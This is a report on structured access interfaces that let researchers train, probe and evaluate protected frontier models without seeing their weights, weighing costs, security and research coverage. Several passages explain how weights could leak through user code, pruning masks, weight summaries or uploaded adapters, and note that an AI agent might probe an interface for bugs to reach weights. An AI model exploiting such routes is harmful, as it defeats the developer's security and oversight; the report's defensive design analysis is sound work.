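Servers save money by processing several users' requests together in one batch. Activation calls make this riskier because the activations of every request in the batch sit in the same block of memory. The server has to ensure that callers can read and change only the rows for their own prompts. Otherwise, one user could see another's data or alter their experiment. NNsight already separates prompts within a batch, so code attached to one prompt can access only that prompt's rows, according to its package page.

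Steering also complicates reuse of the KV cache. Servers often keep the cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it for other requests that begin the same way. After a steering call, the cached keys and values in the later layers reflect the changed activations, so the server must not reuse them for other requests and has to repeat some work it would otherwise skip.

Simple interventions require very little arithmetic. Adding a steering vector in Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 additions per token, while a single layer uses about 218 million weights. Copying activations at scale is more demanding. If Goodfire's 3 billion activations had 10,000 numbers each and were copied over a 12-hour night, the server would have had to write out about 1.4 GB per second.

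User programs can cause much longer delays. NNsight pauses the model whenever it passes a value to the user's code, and resumes only when the code requests another value or finishes. On a shared server, one user's slow calculation could delay everyone in the batch. When a model is spread across several GPUs, NNsight may also have to collect the pieces of a value, run the user's code on every GPU and split the result again. A provider would need time limits, and might want to run long programs in separate batches.

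Remote access also adds a delay. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested activation patching on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found that sending the work to NDIF added about the same delay at every size. Remote runs were still faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more, mainly because NDIF had already loaded the weights. Users of a training interface already work with loaded weights, so an activation call would add the delay without saving them any loading time.

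The most serious drawback of user programs is that they run a user's code on the machines that hold the weights. Fixed calls for returning activations, training standard probes and adding a steering vector avoid this, because the caller sends only text, numbers and settings. With small user programs, security depends on the software that checks and runs them. A bug in that software could let a program reach the weights directly, and an AI agent with access to the interface could try many programs to find such a bug.

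Restricting the program to a short list of operations on activations would reduce this risk, but the provider would still have to limit every output the program can send back. NNsight, for example, returns the text of print statements to the user, so a program could leak numbers that way even if the server capped its saved results.

Anthropic's internal system Garçon, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, lets researchers inspect and modify models on a remote cluster by running arbitrary code. Users can't safely share a model this way, so each needs a separate copy. A copy of a model with 975 billion parameters would fill at least 14 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each. Garçon saves researchers from setting up the model themselves, but anyone who can run arbitrary code on the machines that hold the weights can probably read them.

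For a protected model, a company could therefore start with the fixed calls and add server-side training of autoencoders. Together, these would support most interpretability methods that need only the residual stream. The company could reserve small programs for experiments such as activation patching, and have a person review each new kind of program before it runs.

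## Adding calls that act on the weights inside the server

Pruning or retraining a model requires changing its weights, but the researcher does not always need to see them. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classifies the kinds of access that safety researchers use and notes that deleting part of a model can teach a researcher something without revealing the deleted values.

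A provider could therefore add calls that change or measure the weights on the server and return only text, a few numbers or the name of a stored copy. These calls differ widely in cost and in how much they could reveal about the weights.

### A choice of optimizers

The caller names an optimizer and its settings at the start of a run. Each `optim_step` then applies that optimizer and returns the same confirmation as now, so the caller receives no new information. On adapters, a caller could compare AdamW with sMuon, the version of Muon built for adapters. Comparing AdamW with ordinary Muon would also require a run that trains all the weights.

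Each new optimizer requires work on the server. Adam updates each weight separately, so a training system can divide a layer's weights among many GPUs and let each GPU update its own share. NVIDIA explains that Muon needs the gradients of a whole layer at once, so splitting a layer this way requires extra communication between GPUs. Its engineers responded with a layout that assigns whole layers to different GPUs.

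### Full fine-tuning with the checkpoints kept on the server

To train every weight, the caller sends the same text, loss and settings as for an adapter. The server updates a private copy of the model and returns log-probabilities and the loss. The caller can save the copy under a name and use that name to generate text or resume training. With this call, researchers could continue pretraining on billions of tokens or test whether a safeguard survives retraining with no limit on the rank of the weight update.

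Redwood Research thinks an interface could easily support this, but notes that it would lose the efficiency of batching different users' runs together. Moritz and Griggs, two developers of the open-source training library SkyRL, say one base model can serve thousands of adapter users. With full fine-tuning, each user's weights diverge from the first step, so each run needs its own copy.

The table estimates the memory for a model with 1 trillion parameters. It assumes 2 bytes for each weight and gradient, 4 bytes for each of Adam's two running averages, and an adapter one sixty-fourth the size of the model.

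| What the server holds | Full fine-tuning, per user | Adapter, per user |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 2 TB | None, since all users share one 2 TB copy |
| Adapter | None | 0.03 TB |
| Gradients | 2 TB | 0.03 TB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 TB | 0.13 TB |
| Total | 12 TB | 0.19 TB |

Ten users would need 120 TB of memory for full fine-tuning, or 3.9 TB with adapters, including the shared copy. This estimate leaves out activations, which also take up memory, and the tricks that providers use to save memory.

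Published hardware figures are close to this. Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks scales frontier model training* describes a service that trains Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Full fine-tuning uses 64 of Nvidia's B200 chips, with about 12 TB of memory in total. Adapter training uses 8 of the larger B300 chips, with a little over 2 TB in total. The model fits only because Fireworks stores the frozen experts at about a quarter of their usual size, which works because training never updates them. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, moving Adam's running averages between GPU and ordinary memory cut peak GPU memory by over 40%.

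Reinforcement learning adds a second copy of the weights, because the machines that generate text are usually separate from the machines that train. After each update, the trainer sends about 31 GB with an adapter, but would have to send 2 TB with full fine-tuning. According to Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence*, sending only the compressed difference between successive versions reduces this by up to ten times, to about 200 GB here. A run of 1,000 updates would still move 200 TB. A company can't protect its weights by capping traffic on that link, so it would have to defend the text-generating machines as carefully as the trainers.

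Repeatedly merging adapters into a private copy of the weights would take less space, about 2.2 TB per user, because the server wouldn't store gradients or running averages for the whole model. But it risks the extra forgetting described earlier.

### Why the trained weights must stay on the server

Tinker lets users download what they have trained. Allowing this for a protected model would be a serious mistake with either full fine-tuning or merging, because the file would contain the model itself. A thief who obtained a fully fine-tuned checkpoint would not need to recover the original weights, since the fine-tuned model probably has nearly all the same abilities. According to Fireworks AI, a full checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB, or 2 bytes per parameter. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a merged model also takes up gigabytes, while an adapter exported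 on its own takes up only megabytes.

A company that releases several fine-tuned versions of a private model can also expose the private model itself. Published work has recovered base weights from several fine-tuned releases of the same model. Each release is the same base plus a comparatively simple change, so comparing enough of them can separate the base from the changes.

Letting users download only the change in the weights after full fine-tuning would still reveal information about the original values, because weight decay makes part of each change proportional to the weight itself.

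### Uploading an adapter

Here the caller sends the matrices A and B, and the server checks their shapes, attaches them to the base model and returns a name. A researcher could then delete parts of a downloaded adapter and test what remains, as Ward and colleagues did with their rank-1 adapter. The researcher could also merge two adapters on a laptop and load the result, or install a ROME edit if other calls supplied the numbers needed to calculate it.

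This call is the easiest to find in commercial services, though mainly for generating text. Sail Research's *LoRAs* describes adapter uploads for Kimi K2.6 with a maximum rank of 32. The service rejects adapters that don't fit the model, and it can also generate text directly from checkpoints stored on Tinker. Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* describes a similar upload feature.

Uploads would also help researchers invent methods if `forward_backward` returned the adapter's gradients. The caller could then compute an update locally with any rule and send back the new A and B. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million numbers, or 6 MB, so a cap of 1 GB of outgoing data per day would allow about 170 steps per day. The trillion-parameter model's adapter would use 31 GB per step, which is 31 times that daily cap.

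Uploading adapters creates two risks that training on the server does not. A caller who can choose A and B freely can design an adapter that makes some internal value visible in the log-probabilities, so a provider should treat uploading as a form of activation access. The provider also can't inspect the training data for an adapter that someone trained or altered elsewhere, and would have to judge the adapter by its behaviour.

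### Pruned copies

For pruning, the caller names a rule, such as magnitude pruning or Wanda, and gives the share of weights to remove and any sample text the rule requires. The server applies the rule to a copy of the model and returns the copy's name. Researchers could then measure how a protected model's refusals change as it loses 10%, 30% or 50% of its weights.

For each request, the server can store a mask instead of a whole new model. The mask records, with one bit per weight, whether to delete that weight. For a trillion weights it takes 125 GB, compared with 2 TB for a full copy. Running the pruned model still requires GPU memory for its weights, so a pruned model that many researchers share takes much less memory per person than a private one.

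The mask should stay on the server because, under magnitude pruning, it shows which weights are smaller than some threshold, and masks for many thresholds would reveal the approximate size of every weight. Providers would also have to restrict calls that remove chosen parts of a model. Removing a whole neuron or attention head is a standard experiment, but a caller who could remove one weight at a time and watch the log-probabilities could start to measure individual weights.

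The same code could support the sparse training that Gao and colleagues used, but only with full fine-tuning or a newly created model.

### Quantized copies

A provider could let callers specify a compressed format, such as 4-bit AWQ, in an ordinary `sample` request. The server would run a copy of the model in that format and return text and log-probabilities. At 4.5 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 0.56 TB, and all callers can share the same copy. This call reveals little more than sampling already does, and it would be enough for comparisons like Kaya's.

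The company may have already made the copy. Inkling, for example, comes in 16-bit and calibrated 4-bit versions, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

A researcher with an adapter also needs to choose whether the server rounds the weights before or after merging the adapter, because the order can change the result. Suppose the base weight is 0.23, the available rounded values include 0.15 and 0.25, and the adapter subtracts 0.04. If the server rounds the base weight first and then applies the adapter, it gets 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. If it merges first, the weight becomes 0.19, which rounds to 0.15. A company that plans to merge before deployment has to test the merged version, and each adapter then needs its own compressed copy of the model.

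### New small models

This call lets the caller pick an architecture from a list, set its size, and choose the data and optimizer. The server creates a model with random weights, trains it, and returns the loss curve. It can usually return the weights as well, since a new small model contains nothing secret. A list with one ordinary transformer at several sizes would be enough to repeat the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues.

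A company could get the same result more simply by giving researchers separate computers that hold no protected weights, where they could run any code. The call is more useful when the architecture itself is secret, or when AI agents do the research and the company wants a record of everything they train.

Bucknall and Trager recommend model families as a cheaper option. These are sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. They also list access to snapshots from different stages of training as useful. A provider could pretrain a model family once and offer every member as a base model. Researchers could then study how the effects of fine-tuning grow with size, but they still couldn't change the pretraining.

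### Summaries of the weights

The caller names an analysis and one or two stored models, and the server returns a small set of numbers. The server could count the intruder dimensions in each matrix of a fine-tuned model, or return each matrix's singular values. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 singular values, and the caller can't reconstruct the matrix from those values because they don't determine the singular vectors. If the checkpoints from full fine-tuning can't leave the server, researchers will need a call like this to learn anything about how the weights changed.

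Even a small summary can reveal individual weights if the caller chooses which weights it covers. Suppose the server reports the average of any group of weights. If three weights average 0.2 and adding a fourth raises the average to 0.3, the total has risen from 0.6 to 1.2, so the fourth weight is 0.6. The provider should summarise only whole matrices, round the answers and limit the number of requests.

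Bucknall and Trager also list custom functions that compute on a model's internals. Their safety depends on what they may return, since a function that returns its input lets the caller download those internals.

| Call | Research it admits | What comes back | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer chosen by name | Comparing known optimizers | A confirmation | New update rules |
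| Full fine-tuning without download | Continued pretraining, retraining tests with no rank limit | Log-probabilities, text and a checkpoint name | Pretraining from random weights, direct study of the result |
| Adapter upload | Edited or merged adapters, edits to single facts | A name, then text | High-rank changes |
| Pruning by a named rule | How known rules affect behaviour | A name, then text | New rules, study of which weights went |
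| Sampling from a quantized copy | Safety tests of compressed models | Text and log-probabilities | New rounding methods |
| Small model from a list | Scaling, data filtering and poisoning studies | A loss curve, usually the weights | New architectures |
| Fixed weight analysis | Comparing checkpoints | A few numbers per matrix | Open-ended exploration, parameter decomposition |

### Choosing a method or submitting code

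In all of these calls, the server runs the provider's code, and the caller supplies names, numbers, text or an adapter. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) praise the Tinker design for separating research from infrastructure. That separation works for new losses and rewards, which need only log-probabilities. A new pruning rule needs the weights, so it has to run on the provider's side.

A fixed set of server calls can offer only methods that already exist, so it is poorly suited to inventing new ones. It works well for replication and comparison, because everyone uses the same implementation and can tune each method separately.

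Take a researcher who suspects that pruning makes models refuse less because ordinary sample text rarely activates the parts of the model that support refusal. Their new rule multiplies each weight by two input sizes added together,

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · (‖Xⱼ‖ + ‖Hⱼ‖)

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j on ordinary text, as in Wanda, and ‖Hⱼ‖ is its size on harmful requests. Suppose a row has two weights of 1 and the researcher wants to delete one. The first input has sizes 5 and 0, and the second has sizes 3 and 3. The new rule gives scores of 5 and 6, so it deletes the first weight.

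The closest option on the menu is Wanda with both kinds of text as its sample. Wanda adds up squares before taking the root, so its scores are √(25 + 0) = 5 and √(9 + 9) = 4.2, and it deletes the second weight. Repeating the harmful requests four times would raise the second score to √(9 + 36) = 6.7, which would make Wanda match the new rule in this row but not in every row. The researcher can learn in an afternoon whether adding harmful requests helps a protected model keep refusing, but not whether their formula is better than Wanda's.

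To test the formula, the researcher would write it as a short function, debug it on an open model, where they have full access, and submit it to the provider. Someone reads the function, and the server runs it in an isolated process with no network connection. It receives W and the two lists of sizes and may return only scores. The provider's own code deletes the weights, so the function never writes to the model. The researcher gets back the name of the pruned copy.

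The function reads every weight and its scores affect what the pruned model writes, so a malicious function could still leak information slowly through the model's outputs. A reviewer can rule that out fairly confidently for a few lines of arithmetic, but not for a method that brings its own software libraries. Review also takes time, so a researcher who tries twenty versions would test most of them on the open model and submit only the last. If the rule works, the provider can add it to the menu for everyone else.

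Providers could also accept formulas built from a short list of operations. The new rule, magnitude pruning and Wanda all use only absolute values, sums, products and the size of each input. A program could check such a formula automatically, much as NDIF's original design allowed only listed operations on activations. SparseGPT wouldn't fit because it also adjusts the weights it keeps. Formulas would let researchers invent variations on known rules, which probably covers many of the ideas they want to try. Other ideas would still need reviewed code.

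### What services have added by late 2026

Services have made the most progress on full fine-tuning. Fireworks AI offers training calls closely modelled on Tinker's, and its *FiretitanServiceClient & TrainingClient* shows that a caller who sets the adapter rank to 0 trains every weight instead. *What is the Training API?* says the company offers adapter training on a shared pool of machines, but full fine-tuning only on machines reserved for one customer, who must first arrange this with the company. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* claims that most other training services train only adapters.

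Fireworks AI mostly hosts open models and lets customers download the models they train, but it also offers the nearest precedent for keeping trained weights on the server. Its launch page, *Train and deploy frontier models on one platform*, states that customers who fine-tune closed models can generate text from those models and train them further, but can't download them. The page is hosted outside the company's domain, so it's weaker evidence than the documentation.

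Tinker has moved more slowly in this direction. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's documentation listed image input and full fine-tuning as features the lab expected to add. The lab has since added image input but not full fine-tuning.

In October 2025, SkyRL's developers released open-source software for running a Tinker-like service. According to SkyRL, users have been able to run any Tinker script on their own GPUs since February 2026. NovaSky-AI's *Releases* lists both adapters and full fine-tuning as supported features. TuFT, another open-source project, lets several users share one installation through Tinker's client software. A company could install software like this on locked-down servers instead of writing its own, but it would have to add the restrictions on downloads, because these projects mainly serve people who already control the machines and the weights.

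Support for the other calls is limited. Fireworks trains with simulated 8-bit rounding and uses matching number formats for training and text generation, which helps the model that generates text match the one the customer trained. A researcher studying the effects of rounding would need to choose different formats for the two. On the Fireworks reference page, `optim_step` takes Adam's settings, and the company describes other optimizers for mixture-of-experts models as "in development". The training reference pages of Tinker and Fireworks list no call for pruning or analysing weights.

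Commercial services have little reason to add those last two calls. Anyone who wants to prune Kimi K2.5 or study its weights can download it, and most paying customers want a better model for their product. A company that wanted such calls for a protected model would probably have to build them itself.

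## How much safety and capabilities research is excluded

The share of AI research that an adapter-based interface excludes depends on how it is measured. Of the published papers that needed an open model's weights, between a third and almost nine tenths did something other than fine-tuning. Measured by computing power, the excluded share is probably large, because pretraining uses so much of it. But much of the excluded work can run on small or public models. According to one informed estimate, most researchers at AI companies could do their work without access to dangerous weights. Researchers who do need that access are probably more common in safety research than in capabilities research, which is aimed at making models more capable or cheaper to run.

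### Published papers

The broadest count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers that mention one of eight families of open models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, in the title or abstract. These were up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. They kept the 258 papers that used a model in a way that required its weights, and sorted what the researchers did into seven uses. The last two columns of the table apply the three questions from the start of this report to each use.

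| Use | Share of papers | Does it fit Tinker's calls? | Would a proxy model do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly | Often, unless the question is about one particular model |
| Examination of a model's internals | 27% | Only studies of the loss or log-probabilities | Yes for developing methods, no for explaining a protected model |
| Compression | 27% | No | Yes, until the final check on the model to be deployed |
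| Modification, such as editing facts or lengthening the context | 16% | Rarely | Usually |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | It runs, but the adapter may be too small | Usually |
| Combination, such as merging two models | 8% | No | Usually |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | No | Yes, with an early checkpoint of the same size |

The shares add up to 154% because many papers fall under several uses. Fine-tuning appears in 174 of the 258 papers, so the other 84 (33%) used the weights only in other ways. The six other shares add up to 87%, so between 33% and 87% of the papers used the weights for something besides fine-tuning, depending on how much those six uses overlap. Miller and colleagues have published their notes on each paper, so anyone could count the overlap exactly.

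Miller and colleagues asked whether the work in fine-tuning papers could have been done through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is more limited than Tinker. Even an exact count would therefore not equal the share that Tinker excludes. In June 2025 OpenAI's service accepted up to 512 MB of training data, offered three training methods and let customers set the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

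One of the papers that failed this test introduced SimPO, a simpler form of preference training, which a Tinker user could write as a custom loss. The data limit also matters less on Tinker. A 512 MB file holds roughly 130 million tokens. By Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, training an 8-billion-parameter model on that much data would need an adapter of about rank 48, not far above the default of 32.

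Some fine-tuning methods in the sample still would not fit Tinker, where users can send only tokens and train only adapters on existing matrices. Prefix-tuning, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2021, leaves the weights unchanged and trains extra vectors that the model treats like earlier text. Another method adds random noise to the token vectors during training.

Other entries make the excluded share look too large. Quantized LoRA, which stores the frozen base model at low precision so that adapter training fits on a smaller GPU, appears in the study's lists of both fine-tuning and compression techniques. The study also counts FlashAttention, a faster way for GPUs to compute attention, as a modification, and at least seven other papers in the sample used it. Researchers need these techniques when they run models on their own machines, but on Tinker the provider handles memory and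 speed.

If papers with a use other than fine-tuning had 1.3 such uses on average, roughly 67% of all papers would have at least one. Removing the papers that only used a memory-saving or speed-up technique, and those whose continued pretraining could be done with an adapter, might lower the excluded share to about half.

The result also depends on how Miller and colleagues chose the papers. They left out open-model papers that only prompted a model, which any interface can support. In a separate sample, they found 129 papers that used the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3, all by prompting. Adding these to the 258 would lower the range from 33–87% to 22–58%, but the mixture is arbitrary because the team decided how many papers of each kind to read.

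Other omissions make the excluded share look too small. The sample probably contains little work on training new architectures from random weights, because that work doesn't need an existing open model. It also fits an adapter-based interface worst. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers, and few universities can afford large pretraining runs. Companies contributed to 50% but don't publish all their research.

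A count of published papers also misses projects that researchers gave up for lack of access. For a 2023 study, Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said that access to models often determined which projects they pursued. One described whole projects that their lab might have done with better access.

### Safety papers by subject

Bucknall and Trager also counted safety papers separately, collecting 66 published between 2020 and April 2023. Thirty came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited some of those 30.

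| Area | Papers | Main access the research needs | Does it fit Tinker's calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | Reading and changing a model's internals | Mostly not |
| Alignment, or making models follow users' intentions | 19 | Fine-tuning | Mostly |
| Evaluation of abilities and safety | 15 | Sampling | Almost entirely |
| Robustness to attacks and unfamiliar inputs | 7 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities and gradients | Partly |

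If interpretability is the only excluded area, a Tinker-like interface excludes 38% of these papers. Adding robustness raises the share to 48%, close to the guess of about half for the CSET sample. The excluded work here is mostly interpretability, whereas in the CSET sample it includes a lot of compression.

Few of these safety papers needed a model that a company would want to protect. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisation, 9 used open models and 2 used both. So at most 16 of the 66 safety papers, or 24%, could have been interpretability work on protected models. The real figure is probably much lower, because researchers often build toy models for experiments. Bucknall and Trager mention studies of one-layer transformers with as few as four attention heads, and one interviewee said that no interpretability technique was mature enough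 to run on the largest models.

Since 2023, Goodfire has collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, so model size is less of an obstacle than it was. The share of interpretability research that uses very capable models has probably risen.

### Researchers

In a post for Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris writes that most machine learning research and engineering inside AI companies, "perhaps the vast majority", could plausibly be done without access to the weights of powerful models. He suggests defining dangerous weights as those of models more capable than any available in October 2025, when he wrote the post. Newer models have since passed that threshold.

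The estimate combines two groups of projects. The first would run through an interface like Tinker and includes most research on reinforcement learning algorithms, new training environments and how training affects a model's personality. The second needs fuller access than Tinker gives, but only to models that are not dangerous. It includes pretraining and optimizer research, so the estimate doesn't imply that most research fits the interface.

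The estimate, like Shlegeris's figure of 90% for fine-tuning researchers, is one person's judgement, and he gives no count of people or projects to support it. He also writes that, unlike many AI company staff, he hadn't known that such a good interface design existed, which is a reason for caution about his picture of how those staff work.

Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because the relevant facts are internal to the companies. Charnock and colleagues grade the information a company might give outside evaluators as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and they list employee access provisions only under comprehensive.

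Shlegeris thinks the interface might use computing power less efficiently than custom code. He expects researchers to put more work into efficiency as AI takes over more AI research. If research labour becomes cheap while chips stay expensive, a fixed set of calls becomes less attractive than code written for each experiment. He also doesn't know how the share of work that needs access to weights will change as the amount of research labour grows.

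He argues that an interface would be worthwhile even if 10% of researchers still needed direct access, because a company could concentrate its monitoring on them. The 10% is illustrative, and reaching it would also depend on how the company grants access. If 10% of projects needed protected weights and each researcher joined five randomly assigned projects a year, 41% of researchers would need access at some point in the year (1 − 0.9⁵). Specialisation would reduce this, since the same interpretability researchers would need access repeatedly.

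If a company gave people permanent access after their first such project, far more than 10% of its researchers could end up with access. Granting access for one project at a time would avoid this. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar practice for outside auditors, who can receive temporary accounts that expire automatically and are limited to the information their role requires.

### Computing power

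Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic training data, the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run, and other work.

An adapter-based interface can't support the final pretraining runs or the scaling experiments. It can support synthetic data generation, which needs only the `sample` call, and part of the basic research. Epoch AI doesn't give separate amounts for these activities, so the excluded share could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly all of the total.

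A high figure is more likely because pretraining experiments are much larger than adapter experiments. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on 550 billion tokens. Schulman estimates that adapter training takes about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per token. At that rate, one such pretraining run takes as much computation as about 800 adapter runs on a billion tokens each, for a model of the same size. A team that did one pretraining run and 800 adapter runs would have used the interface for more than 99% of its experiments but only about half of its computing power.

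According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, other AI labs also use most of their research computing for experiments, and OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The 2024 split may not hold at that scale, especially if reinforcement learning now takes a larger share.

The result also depends on whether the total includes computing for customers. Epoch AI uses press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and infers that it spent another $2.7 billion running them for customers. Running models for customers uses protected weights, but researchers don't need to hold those weights. Including this computing would add about 40% of the combined spending to the part that already goes through central servers.

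The amount of computing power that research uses is a poor measure of its security risk. A scaling experiment can occupy thousands of chips and produce only small models not worth stealing. Quantizing the final model takes very little computation but gives the person doing it a reason to load the company's most valuable weights.

### Moving capabilities research to proxy models

All 258 papers in the CSET sample used models whose weights anyone could download, and most of those models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In that sense, none of the research needed protected weights. Some of it produced methods that spread well beyond the models used to develop them. FlashAttention used GPT-2, and other developers have since widely adopted and improved the method. FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention, only faster, so its correctness does not depend on the model's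 capability.

The same reasoning applies to much of performance engineering. Multiplying two matrices usually takes the same time whatever numbers they contain, so an engineer can measure the speed of new code with random weights. Some measurements depend on training. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the router assigns tokens to experts, and an uneven split leaves some GPUs waiting for others. Shlegeris suggests early checkpoints for most of this work because they have the right size and a partly trained router.

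Early checkpoints may still be harmful, though, because a model improves fastest at the start of training. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed was within about 0.3 of its final loss after 8% of its pretraining. A frontier model at the same point in training might already be as capable as a good finished model of an earlier generation. A company would have to test a checkpoint's abilities before deciding who can have it.

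The case for proxies is stronger in pretraining, architecture and optimizer research, because most of these experiments already train small new models. Shlegeris adds that if reinforcement learning supplies much of a model's ability, pretrained models may not be very dangerous, and even the full-size pretrained model would then need less protection.

That argument depends on how hard the reinforcement learning is to repeat. In Schulman's experiments, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, so the missing abilities may require only a small change to the weights. A thief who had the pretrained model would still need good training problems and a lot of computing power to find that change. These requirements are obstacles for a criminal group but less so for a rival company or a state, so a company would be unwise to leave a full-size pretrained model lightly guarded.

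Proxies are not enough when a method's value changes with scale, as happened with Muon's weight decay, or when its effect depends on the final model's exact weights, as it can with quantization. Even then, only the staff who operate the largest run or compress the final model need access to the weights.

Only a few tasks in capabilities research therefore require direct access to protected weights, mainly operating the largest training runs and preparing finished models for deployment. These tasks may use a lot of computing power but probably involve few people.

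### Safety research on the protected model

Safety researchers can't move to proxies as easily as capabilities researchers can, because they often want to know something about one particular model. A company that finds a better optimizer on a small model can usually expect some benefit on a large one, but it learns little about whether its most capable model deceives people by finding no sign of deception in a small one.

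Seven of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed raised the related problem of studying abilities that appear only in larger models. One gave the example of variable binding, in which a user tells a model that x and y stand for certain words and then uses x and y in their place. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this easily, while large open models of the time, including one with 20 billion parameters, struggled. The researcher questioned whether it was worth studying how a model performs a task it can't reliably do.

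Open models have improved greatly since 2023, and Tinker now offers a trillion-parameter model. Studying variable binding is unlikely to require a closed model today. But each new generation of frontier models may have abilities that public models lack, and safety researchers would especially want to study the most worrying ones.

Much of this work needs the protected model but not its weights. Bucknall and Trager point out that most research on such abilities is behavioural, so researchers often need only to sample from the model and from smaller versions of it, which help them find the size at which an ability appears. Fine-tuning through an interface can also produce important safety results. In one paper that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers used OpenAI's limited service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which weakened its refusals. Training it on a harmless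 dataset of more than 50,000 examples unintentionally weakened them too. Tinker's calls would allow the same experiment with much more control over the training.

Interpretability remains the hardest area of research to support. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said researchers needed "full code access to the model", at least for the time being. Another thought some experiments could run without revealing any internal numbers. For example, in causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, a server could change the activations itself and return only a map of which parts of the model mattered. A third objected that even such a map would reveal much about the architecture, including the number and size of the model's components. That would matter less to a company whose interpretability researchers already know the architecture than to one that gives outsiders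 access.

The more optimistic readers of Redwood Research's post think residual-stream calls would cover most interpretability research on frontier models. If they are right, the only safety research that would still need protected weights is attribution graphs, parameter decomposition and similar attempts to explain a whole computation. Without such calls, interpretability researchers would lose access to the protected model, while most capabilities researchers would continue working with proxies.

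Evaluation could also come to need more access than Tinker provides. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager's interviewees considered sampling sufficient for many evaluations, but some expected this to change as models became more capable. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues cited studies in which methods that work on a model's internals found dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed entirely. They describe three levels of access for outside evaluators, each associated with a different situation.

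| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| Grey-box | Also see log-probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune on their own data | A release with significantly greater capabilities |
| White-box | Also read and change activations, see gradients and fine-tune with their own loss function | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

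Tinker does not fit any single level of access because it allows custom loss functions, which belong to the white-box level, but does not expose activations, which evaluators would already have at the grey-box level. An evaluator using a Tinker-like interface could try hard to bring out a model's hidden abilities through training, but could not check whether the model internally represents that it is being tested.

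A company can provide even white-box access without handing over its weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest using an interface, which would need the limits discussed earlier for activation calls, or having evaluators work on the company's premises.

Outside evaluators usually have only black-box access and little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Even an adapter-only interface would be a large improvement for these evaluators, because they could fine-tune the model and see its log-probabilities.
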